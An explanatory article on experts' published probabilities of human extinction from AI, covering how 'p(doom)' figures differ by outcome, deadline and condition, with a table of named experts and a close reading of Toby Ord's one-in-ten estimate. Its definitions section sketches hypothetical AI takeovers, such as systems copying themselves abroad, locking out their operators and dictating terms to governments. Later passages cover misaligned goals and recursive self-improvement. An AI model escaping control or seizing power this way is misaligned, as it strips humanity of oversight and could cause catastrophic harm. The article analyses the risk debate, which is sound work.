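# Expert estimates of human extinction from AI: how far they differ, and why public figures can be lower than private beliefs

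## What does a probability of extinction from AI measure?

Since about 2023, AI researchers, company executives and forecasters have regularly stated a probability that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The figures run from under 0.01% to over 95%. Even one person's figures can differ. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that he put the risk above 50% but told people 10 to 20%. The spread exists partly because people disagree about what AI will do, and partly because they are answering different questions.

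### Degrees of belief

An expert's probability of extinction from AI is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It isn't a measured frequency, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built superhuman AI, as insurers have records of fires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that no standard method exists for arriving at a credence. Each person weighs up how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to make safe and how well governments will cope. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

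A person whose credence in extinction from AI by 2100 is 10% considers it as likely as drawing a black ball on the first try from a bag of ten black balls and ninety white ones. For elections and football matches, a bet can also show what a credence means. Someone at 10% should pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

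Later events will also provide little evidence of whether the estimate was accurate. Forecasters check a person's calibration by seeing whether about one in ten of the events the person gave a 10% probability happened. Extinction is a single, unrepeatable event, so there is no such record to check, and humanity's survival to 2100 would fit an estimate of 10% nearly as well as one of 0.01%.

It's tempting to conclude that the number means nothing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the gap in how people hear it: inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears something like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison is fairer than it may look from inside the laboratory. An aircraft figure would rest on test flights and crash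 records, so one more piece of evidence would barely move it, whereas a credence about AI might double or halve after a year of surprising research. But for somebody deciding today whether to board, 10% out of ignorance and 10% out of statistics are the same reason to stay on the ground. (A person who honestly can't choose between 0.1% and 50% would do better to state that range than to pick a number from the middle of it.)

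### Which outcome

Human extinction is the death of every human being. For example, a small group might use an AI system to design several diseases and release them together, killing even the last isolated communities within a few years. This would count as extinction from AI even though people used the AI to do the killing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an argument for extinction has to explain more than how a disaster begins. Because people live far apart and in very different circumstances, the argument must also show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

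Existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a usage that comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. For example, AI-run cyberattacks could set off a war that destroys industry everywhere, and the few million survivors might never rebuild it. Sienicki and Sienicki call this irreversible civilisational collapse. If the survivors' descendants did rebuild, even a thousand years later, the war would still have been horrific, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe. Nobody alive at the time could be sure whether the loss was permanent.

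Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. It could happen without a disaster. Companies, courts and armies could hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better, until a century later people are healthy and rich but can no longer change course. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not enough, because people have not permanently lost control as long as they could realistically take the decisions back. Disempowerment is a form of existential catastrophe under the definition above, but a person who finds the comfortable version tolerable may leave it out of their estimate without saying so.

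An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize decisive control against human wishes, whether or not people die. The other terms describe outcomes. For example, systems that run a country's data centres might copy themselves abroad, lock out their operators and dictate terms to governments. That could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. If people regained control twenty years later, there would have been a takeover but no existential catastrophe. Extinction can also happen without a takeover, as it did in the extinction example, where diseases killed everyone.

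Extinction is a kind of existential catastrophe under these definitions, so a person's probability of extinction should not exceed their probability of existential catastrophe for the same period and conditions. Neither extinction nor takeover is a kind of the other, so either can be more likely.

### Conditions and deadlines

An unconditional estimate is the probability that something happens, while a conditional estimate is the probability that it happens if something else does. For example, "If anyone builds AI that outperforms people at everything, there is a 20% chance that it kills us all" is a conditional estimate. The person who says this may think such AI is only 50% likely to be built this century. If she sees no other way for AI to cause extinction in that time, her unconditional estimate for the century is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, which is consistent with her conditional estimate of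 20%.

Longer chains work the same way. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from four steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI (AI that remakes the economy) arrives, and p₂ is the probability that AI then takes over. Given a takeover, p₃ is the probability that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human interests. p₄ covers an AI that is well aligned but not corrigible, meaning that people can no longer correct it. In this model, a takeover by an AI that is both aligned and corrigible leads to abundance rather than doom. "Takeover" here includes more than a seizure of power against human wishes.

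In an invented example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives and, if it does, a 50% chance that it takes over. They think a takeover has a 30% chance of leading to doom in one way and, if that doesn't happen, a 10% chance of leading to it in another. Their overall chance of takeover is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and their overall chance of doom is 0.12 + 0.028, or about 15%. The chance of doom is 18.5% if transformative AI arrives, and 37% if it takes over. They could truthfully answer 15%, 18.5% or 37%, depending on which of these events they assume.

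The assumption people most often leave unstated is how humanity will respond to the danger. One person thinks that an unrestrained race to build superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, but she expects governments to stop it in time, so she says 5%. Another agrees with her on every point but says 90%, because he is estimating the risk if nobody stops the race. Listeners will wrongly take her for an optimist about the technology, when her low number depends on other people being alarmed enough to act.

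An estimate also depends on its deadline. The probability of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2050, and it may be far higher. A steady risk of 1% a year would come to 9.6% over ten years, 22% over twenty-five and 63% over a hundred. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger to fall mostly in the few years after superhuman systems appear. Someone with this view who expects those systems by 2035 will give nearly the same figure for 2050 as for 2100. If she expects them in 2080, her figure for 2050 will be close to zero, but her figure for 2100 may be large. The phrase "this century" is also ambiguous, since some people take it to mean "before 2100" and others "in the next hundred years".

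### Odds, medians and means

Odds show large differences between probabilities near zero more clearly than percentages do. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is 1 to 9, 50% is 1 to 1, and 60% is 3 to 2. Going from 0.01% to 1% adds less than one percentage point but multiplies the odds by about a hundred. Going from 50% to 60% adds ten points but multiplies the odds by only one and a half.

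Odds are also the natural unit for weighing evidence. If a research result is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, anyone who learns of it should multiply their odds of catastrophe by five. A person at 1% (1 to 99) moves to 5 to 99, just under 5%, while a person at 60% (3 to 2) moves to 15 to 2, about 88%. Both gave the same evidence the same weight, but the gap between them grew from 59 percentage points to about 83.

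A single figure for a group depends on whether you use the median or the mean. Suppose five people put the probability at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are listed in order, is 5%. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of people, is 15.6%. Four of the five gave a number below the mean, because the 60% answer raises it. If that answer had been 99%, the mean would be 23.4% and the median would still be 5%.

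The median is the middle person's estimate, so it doesn't depend on how high the highest estimate is, whereas the mean does. Both are valid summaries, and a newspaper could honestly report that these people put the risk at 5% or at nearly 16%. Someone could also average the odds by multiplying the five together and taking the fifth root, which gives a probability of about 6.6% for the original group.

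### "P(doom)"

"P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, after the notation of probability theory. It is the probability that the catastrophe will happen, not that it is already inevitable, as "doom" can suggest. The earliest known use is in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suspected that some of them wanted attention.

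For years, only a small circle used the term. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the dangers. That July, Eisikovits (2023) observed in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for months. The figures reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that drew over 110 million views on the social network X, according to Axios.

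Critics often complain that the term "p(doom)" leaves the outcome, the period and the conditions unspecified. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several meanings people give it. Some mean that AI kills us within five to ten years, and others mean within 80 to 200 years. Others mean that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence, which far exceeds people. King reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means that AI kills us at any time in the future.

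King thinks bare numbers harm the arguments that follow, because two people who exchange them may not notice what they disagree about. They could disagree about whether today's language models can lead to AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align, which are separate questions. He recommends stating which event the number refers to when talking to someone comfortable with probability, and leaving out numbers with everyone else.

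A reader's comment under King's essay illustrates how people can misunderstand each other when they define p(doom) differently. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, but he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice concludes that Bob sees little danger of losing control, although he thinks it more likely than she does.

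People who like the term argue that even a rough number is less vague than "I'm worried about AI", because you can use it to distinguish someone at 0.1% from someone at 50%. That's true when both people have the same outcome in mind. Alice and Bob have different outcomes in mind, so comparing 5% with 90% badly misled her. When two figures are as close as 10% and 20%, a difference in deadline alone could explain the gap.

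### What the speaker is reporting

Fixing the outcome, the period and the conditions still leaves open how the number relates to what the speaker believes.

An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone, before considering what others think. Suppose a researcher works through the arguments on both sides and arrives at a 40% probability of extinction. She knows that most colleagues whose judgement she respects have read the same papers and put the probability near 5%, and she can't find a mistake that they are all making, so she lowers her estimate to 15%. This is her all-things-considered estimate, which gives weight to the opinions of others.

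A month later a parliamentary committee asks her for a number, and she says "about 5%" because she fears the members would stop listening if she gave a higher one. She chose this figure for its audience, so it need not match the other two, and it need not be lower. If she had thought the committee complacent, she might have said 30%.

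## What figures have named experts given?

Most published figures come from interviews, podcasts and posts on X, where people seldom define their terms. The table lists statements by nineteen people, from the lowest figure to the highest. It orders ranges by their midpoint and puts the two people who declined to give a number last. A dash means the published statement has nothing under that heading.

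| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | – | – | April 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade | – | September 2026 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | existential catastrophe | 100 years | – | 2020 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | – | September 2026 |
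| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction | – | – | autumn 2026 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | about 20% | AI destroys humanity | – | – | March 2024 |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | about 20% | "turns out catastrophic" | – | – | July 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | – | – | September 2025 |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | humans "doom themselves", with AI as a cause | – | – | October 2026 |
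| Jan Leike, alignment researcher | 10–90% | "doom" | – | – | July 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | AI takeover | – | transformative AI comes very soon | August 2022 |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | about 50% | humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | within 10 years of powerful AI | someone builds powerful AI | April 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | – | someone builds superintelligence | autumn 2026 |
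| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | about 70% | everyone dead, or something close to it | – | AI stays on its current path | 2026 |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | over 80% | "doom" | – | – | December 2023 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 95% (attributed to him) | everyone dies | – | someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | 2025 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% to 99.999999% | AI wipes out humanity | 100 years | – | 2024 |
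| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | above zero | "doom" | – | – | October 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | above zero | "doom" | – | – | February 2024 |

Some of these figures aren't quite personal estimates. Karnofsky gave the range of views he finds reasonable, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of takeover below 10% or above 90%. Yudkowsky prefers to say that everyone dies, and the percentages attributed to him come mostly from other people. The blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) recorded only that he "seems to think >90%". Hinton, who gave the 10% figure, also said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%.

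### Which figures can be compared

Seven of the nineteen gave a figure between 10% and 25%, but these figures don't all refer to the same outcome or period. Ord's 10% covers any existential catastrophe from AI over a hundred years, while Hinton's covers only the death of everyone within ten. Anyone who accepts Hinton's number should put Ord's event at 10% at least, and probably much higher, because it also includes another ninety years and catastrophes that leave survivors. The outcome Amodei described could occur without anyone dying. Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums, so either could privately believe the risk is 40% without having said anything false.

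Estimates can vary more by outcome than by expert. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous professor on the alignment team of a major laboratory gives a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanent human disempowerment by then. Comparing one expert's extinction figure with another's disempowerment figure could therefore suggest a sharp disagreement where there is none.

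A few of these figures can be compared directly. Hinton and Hubinger both mean the death of all humans within about ten years, and they spoke in the same week of September 2026. Their estimates may not be independent, since Hinton called a 10% figure reasonable just after Hubinger's had spread around the world. Irving and Yudkowsky both mean extinction if someone builds superintelligence, and they really disagree, since Irving puts the chance at about 50% and Yudkowsky thinks it is nearly certain. LeCun also really disagrees with nearly everyone else. He and Hubinger are both talking about everybody dying, but LeCun's odds are more than a thousand times lower.

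The ends of Yampolskiy's range, 99.9% and 99.999999%, come from the same year but are far apart. The first means odds of about a thousand to one in favor of catastrophe, and the second means about a hundred million to one. It's hard to imagine evidence about an unbuilt technology that could justify the second figure.

Figures can be given the wrong date or source when others repeat them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill us all "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger agreed with him and added his own figure, over 10% "within the next decade", in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined the two statements into a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 and attributed it to the researcher who had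 resigned. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also gives the period as "this decade". If the risk were the same each year, a 10% risk over the decade to September 2036 would be only a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Some lists date a range of 5–50% from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to 2025, although he gave it in an online interview in 2011.

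### The reasons behind the figures

LeCun calls any number a wild guess and prefers comparisons. In 2024 he rated extinction from AI as less likely than extinction from an asteroid. In 2026, as Axios reported, he called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The newer claim is much weaker, since someone who puts nuclear holocaust at 5% could agree with it and still put AI at 1%. He has argued for years that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will choose the objectives of the systems they build.

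Other optimists rely on people's ability to react. The Los Angeles Times lists the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug among predicted disasters that didn't happen because people fixed the problem as it emerged. Optimists also point out that AI needs humans to build and run things in the physical world, which gives us a chance to intervene. Prakash Narayanan, an AI commentator, makes an economic version of the argument in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, his debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Narayanan says somebody has to pay for every data centre, so competition will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. That is reassuring only while people control the money. His p(doom) by 2050 is "literally zero", though he gives a 5% chance that by then every human body has been discarded for silicon, which many people would call doom.

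Yudkowsky denies LeCun's premise that engineers will choose the objectives. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the danger for two decades, give their reasons in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue first that AI won't stop at human level. In the board game Go, AI went in one year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Next, they argue that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that they would very probably be the wrong ones. Developers train an AI rather than write its goals into it, and they can't yet tell which goals it has ended up with. They conclude that a system that far outmatched us and had different goals would be lethal, but add that sufficiently aggressive policy could still avert the catastrophe.

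The near-certainty is conditional on someone building superintelligence. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told the writer Yascha Mounk that if anyone does, the most likely outcome is "literally everybody on the planet dying".

If somebody does build it, extinction still requires that the system pursues goals, that those goals are wrong, and that the result kills everyone. At 90% each, these probabilities multiply to about 73%. To reach 95%, each has to be above 98%, which is a lot of confidence about machines nobody has seen. But Yudkowsky's side can apply the same arithmetic to survival. If survival needed three things to go right, each with a one-in-three chance, extinction would be more than 96% likely. Much of the disagreement over his figure is about whether extinction or survival is the outcome that requires several things to happen together.

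Irving's 50% estimate reflects his uncertainty about whether companies' plans for aligning superintelligence will work. 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026) reports that he thinks superintelligence could come within two to three years and that the plans might work, but that compelling evidence for them is lacking. A convincing test of the plans should therefore change his estimate substantially.

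Hubinger's reasons resemble Irving's. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He also said that present chatbots pose a low risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so the faults of today's models don't rebut his figure.

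Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, thinks a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. His 70% figure assumes the current path continues, with the United States and China racing and competition weakening oversight. In *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, newsletter writer gcoleman86 treats his forecasting record as support for that figure. The record is impressive, since he anticipated several later developments in AI in a scenario he wrote in 2021. But it shows skill at predicting what AI can do, not whether people will lose control of it, and nobody has a record of predicting that.

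Amodei's figure is harder to examine because "really, really badly", the phrase he used, is so loose. The 25% he stated in 2025 is the top of the range Axios gives for his estimate of a catastrophic outcome, 10–25%. In September 2026 he warned that a swarm of AI systems could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year, as The Irish Times reported. That would be terrible, and it might be one of the things he means by "really, really badly", but it would not by itself be an existential catastrophe.

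### Figures that moved

Aaronson's figure has risen. Astral Codex Ten listed him at 2% in March 2023. Around that time, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he asked himself whether he resisted Yudkowsky's scenario only because he was too much of an academic conformist, and answered that he had published opinions far more likely to get him into trouble. Two years later he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his piece *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that "the least I can do is update". He was giving weight to their judgement because events had confirmed some of it.

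By October 2026 his estimate was 5–50%, "depending on the definition of doom". He includes all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role, so a war that people start and fight with AI could count. The earlier figure of 2% is another blogger's summary of his view, and how far he has moved depends on which definition of doom it was based on. A rise from 2% to 5% multiplies the odds by about two and a half, while a rise to 50% multiplies them by 49.

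Christiano's 2023 estimates cover the period after someone builds powerful AI. He put the probability of takeover at about 20%, well below his 50% for the broader outcome in the table. In September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board, he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. His reason was that AI could enter a rapid cycle of improving itself. Axios reported that he also expects us to lose control permanently if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Without a number, it's impossible to tell whether he has raised his overall probability or only brought the date forward.

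Yudkowsky made his biggest change before anyone used the term p(doom). He had started out believing that advanced AI would be friendly. The largest recent change here is Hendrycks's, from about 20% to over 80% within two years. That multiplies the odds by at least sixteen, but people quote his figure without giving a reason for it. Kokotajlo's estimate has barely changed, from 70–80% in April 2025 to about 70% a year or so later.

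### Declining to give a number

Altman and Hassabis will say only that the risk is above zero. Altman called it "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis called it "worth researching really carefully".

"Non-zero" rules out Narayanan's position and almost nothing else, because every other figure discussed here is above zero or could be. Altman's and Hassabis's additions add little, because even a tiny risk deserves attention when the stakes are this large. A 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800,000 expected deaths, so a person who shared LeCun's estimate could honestly say that the risk was big enough to take seriously, as could a person whose estimate was 60%. The answer shows that the head of a leading AI company won't dismiss the danger, but not whether he thinks his own company should stop.

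An expert who declines to give a figure doesn't necessarily think the risk is low. According to Zeteo, Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but in the same post he called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and said that humanity would be lucky to find a safe path.

Some critics think nobody should offer a number. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that AI researchers have no framework for assigning these probabilities, and that most of them know little about the fields from which they imagine the disaster will come. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the wide spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless", The Irish Times reports. The complaint about expertise has some force against a machine-learning researcher who says that AI will design an unstoppable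 virus, since that is a claim about biology and a virologist may know better. It is weaker against someone worried about losing control of AI systems, which is a question about AI. If Véliz is right that we are clueless, we also have no grounds for saying that AI is safe.

Leike's 10–90% is close to a refusal to estimate, but it is more informative than "non-zero". Leike rejects confidence that disaster will or won't happen, and leaves open whether it is unlikely or probable. Karnofsky defended his similar range by saying that the question is far from easy even if you assume that powerful AI comes soon. The width of such a range hardly matters for many decisions. A government that would act on a 10% risk of catastrophe, for example, can act on the bottom of Leike's range without a more precise estimate.

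### Who gets onto the list

These nineteen people are not a random sample. They are famous, work on AI safety or said something quotable, and many are all three. Shapira's show has a regular segment called "What's Your P(Doom)?", and he often puts the answer in the episode title. Those answers have included 85% from a professor, 0.1% from an economist and zero from Narayanan. Several figures in the most widely copied lists come from the show, including 85% from the researcher Andrew Critch and 12% from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The selection favours both extremes, because someone who thinks the risk is about 3% and has little to add makes a less interesting guest. People who find the whole question silly may never give a number.

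Striking figures also get more attention. When Zeteo copied the posts in September 2026, Hubinger's "over 10%" post had 40.2 million views, and Wolfe's reply, which gave no number, had 506,000. Hubinger leads a team and answered first, so the number can't explain all of the eightyfold difference, but headlines repeated it. Press coverage also highlighted a number when the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with current and former laboratory staff. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* included Nanda's 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", in its summary. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade had recorded interviews with 22 people, released 12 of the interviews, and found its subjects through its own contacts, with safety staff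 over-represented.

Position in the industry may also affect the figures people give. William Leiss and Richard Smith's Simon Fraser University chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, marks everyone who builds or funds AI systems. They say they use the mark to note professional constraints, not to accuse anyone of dishonesty. The mark doesn't predict a person's answer very well. Altman and Amodei run rival AI companies, but Altman declines to give a number and Amodei says 25%.

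Selection could also make the listed figures too low. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a discussion of a poll of safety researchers, suggested that publicity or attribution might select for lower estimates. If people with high estimates are less willing to be named, a table of named experts will miss some of them. Nobody has measured the selection effect in either direction, so the average of the nineteen rows is very weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

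## What does Toby Ord's one in ten assume?

Ord's 10% comes from *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's long-term future. The book gives his best guess of the chance that each threat causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His figure is the oldest in the table of named experts, and he has explained it more fully than most of the others have explained theirs.

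| Threat | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Human-made risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
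| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up well over half of the total. (The separate figures add up to about 19%, not 16.7%, partly because of rounding and partly because simple addition double-counts futures in which two of the disasters would strike.)

Humanity's long survival is evidence that the natural risks are tiny, but not that the risk from AI is. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord points out that our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about one in 500 million. Industrial technology has existed for only a couple of centuries, too short a time to rule out a risk as high as 50% a century. AI that surpasses humans has no track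 record, so the 1 in 10 has to rest on argument and judgement.

### Catastrophe, with or without extinction

Ord told his interviewers that he was not claiming AI is an extinction risk. He said an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, because humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. It might keep them alive for its own purposes, and he counts such permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

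People easily miss this distinction. The interview's web page refers to "Toby's estimate of unaligned AI causing human extinction in the next century". When someone started a LessWrong discussion called *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, a reader pointed out that the 1 in 10 isn't a likelihood of extinction. Ord's figure for extinction alone should be lower, but his table doesn't include one, so it's unclear how much lower.

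Ord also dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which can come long before anyone dies. If AI systems took permanent control in 2110 and the last humans died in 2200, his hundred-year estimate would include that case, but an estimate of extinction by 2120 would not.

### An even chance, then one in five

Ord gets to 10% in two steps. He puts the chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%. If we do, he gives us an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of our future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing it:

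0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord based the 50% largely on other people's estimates. In the book he starts from the overall view of AI experts, who saw "something like a one in two chance" of AI agents outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. He told Wiblin and colleagues that surveys of the public and his own knowledge of the field suggested about the same figure.

The 20% relies more on Ord's own judgment. He argues that humans control the Earth's future, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, because of our intelligence and our ability to communicate and work together. A more intelligent AI would take that advantage away. Researchers trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful, so Ord wonders why anybody would be much more than 80% confident that it will go well. He rejects the habit of starting near zero and demanding proof of danger,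 and thinks a reasonable starting point for the chance of losing control is between 5% and 95%. This is a good answer to someone who starts at zero, but it doesn't show why 20% is better than other figures in that range. If the chance of such AI is still 50%, the ends of his range give overall risks of 2.5% and 47.5%.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, thought 20% was a strong claim about a disaster that nobody wants and that people would have to cause themselves. Ord agreed that the more obvious the danger is, the less likely anyone should be to switch the system on. But nuclear powers built arsenals that could destroy them, because they had strategic reasons to. He also expects the arguments about AI to remain uncertain, so some developers will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%. Those who say 2% will go ahead. If he's right, wide disagreement among experts is itself dangerous,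 because the most optimistic of them will decide for everyone.

Ord's 10% is the product of two probabilities, so someone can disagree with it while sharing his view of how dangerous AI that surpasses humans would be. Suppose she accepts his 20% but thinks such AI is 95% likely to arrive this century. Her overall figure would be 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%, nearly double Ord's.

### The response he counts on

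Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all causes includes a good chance that humanity will take the risks seriously and respond well, an assumption that people who quote his numbers usually leave out. If humanity continues to mostly ignore the risks, his estimate is about 1 in 3. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects humanity to remove one, and thinks it could remove both with a serious effort.

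Ord chose the lower number for the book because a probability normally means the best guess of what will actually happen. "Business as usual" is also hard to define, since it could mean that today's efforts stay at the same level or that they keep growing at the same rate. He admits that his choice awkwardly requires him to predict whether people will follow his own advice.

Ord's 1 in 3 covers all risks together, and he didn't give a business-as-usual figure for AI. The risk from AI is unlikely to stay at 10%, though, because all the other risks combined would then have to rise from about 7% to 23%. If the risk from AI doubled along with the total, it would be 20% overall, or 40% if someone builds AI that surpasses us. These two figures are arithmetic, not Ord's own estimates. So a person who says 20% and assumes that nobody acts to reduce the risk may fully agree with Ord.

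Covid gives some reason to doubt that people will respond to the danger from AI as Ord expects. In 2020 he thought that near misses and unmistakable signs of AI's power would wake people up. He had also written in *The Precipice* that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he says that humanity did unite against Covid for a few months, but then split along the usual national and political lines, and that Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

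Ord found the response to AI more encouraging. Within 16 months, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, a group of former world leaders had called AI an existential threat, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a joint declaration on AI safety. But a government can sign a declaration without giving up much. Covid tested what people do once precautions become burdensome, and on that evidence, the assumption that the risk will be halved seems a bit optimistic.

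### How much precision he claims

Ord thought it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a book about these risks without giving numbers, because a reader couldn't tell whether "serious" meant one in a million or one in ten. He keeps his guesses separate from scientific figures, such as astronomers' estimates of asteroid strikes, and doesn't think his arguments compel anyone to accept his numbers. He means the guesses to show the right order of magnitude. He writes that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means roughly 3% to 30%.

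Even this struck the researcher Michael Aird as surprisingly precise. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) suggests that after years of study a person might still reasonably be unsure of the order of magnitude. A reader replied that being within a factor of three just means having the right order of magnitude, since the midpoint between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a multiplicative scale is a factor of about 3.2 from each. That explains the choice of three but not how Ord could know the order of magnitude. For AI, the possible error is also lopsided, because the true risk could be a hundred times lower than 10% but at most ten times higher.

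Ord thinks considerable disagreement with his estimate would hardly matter. He imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100, and says it wouldn't take much evidence to move one of them to the other's position. (The odds differ by a factor of eleven.) He adds that a risk of either size "would be a key global priority". That seems right for a government deciding whether to fund safety research. It's less obvious when the question is whether to let anyone build the technology, because a person who expects AI to cure most diseases might accept a 1% risk but refuse a 10% one. Ord's larger thesis, that our era is exceptionally dangerous, also depends on the higher number, since AI accounts for most of his total risk estimate.

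### What counts as unaligned, and how many steps

Aird's more serious complaint is that Ord never quite defines "unaligned AI". The term could cover an AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want, one that tries but makes a catastrophic mistake, one that faithfully serves a dictator, or one that serves values people hold now but would reject after more thought. It could also cover a system with no goals of its own that upsets the balance between nuclear powers. Ord concentrates on an AI that seizes control, and mentions a slow slide into an AI-run future and deliberate misuse as "other threats" without giving them numbers. Aird can't tell whether the 10% covers these. If it leaves out some that matter, Ord's real estimate for all catastrophes from AI is higher than 10%.

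Ord's two-step calculation settles part of this. He assigns a 20% chance to humanity failing to stay in charge after creating something more intelligent than itself, which includes losing control gradually as well as in a sudden takeover. A weaker system that set off a nuclear war would not count, because the calculation begins with AI that surpasses us. The dictator is harder to place, since he could belong under AI or among the dystopias in the 1 in 50.

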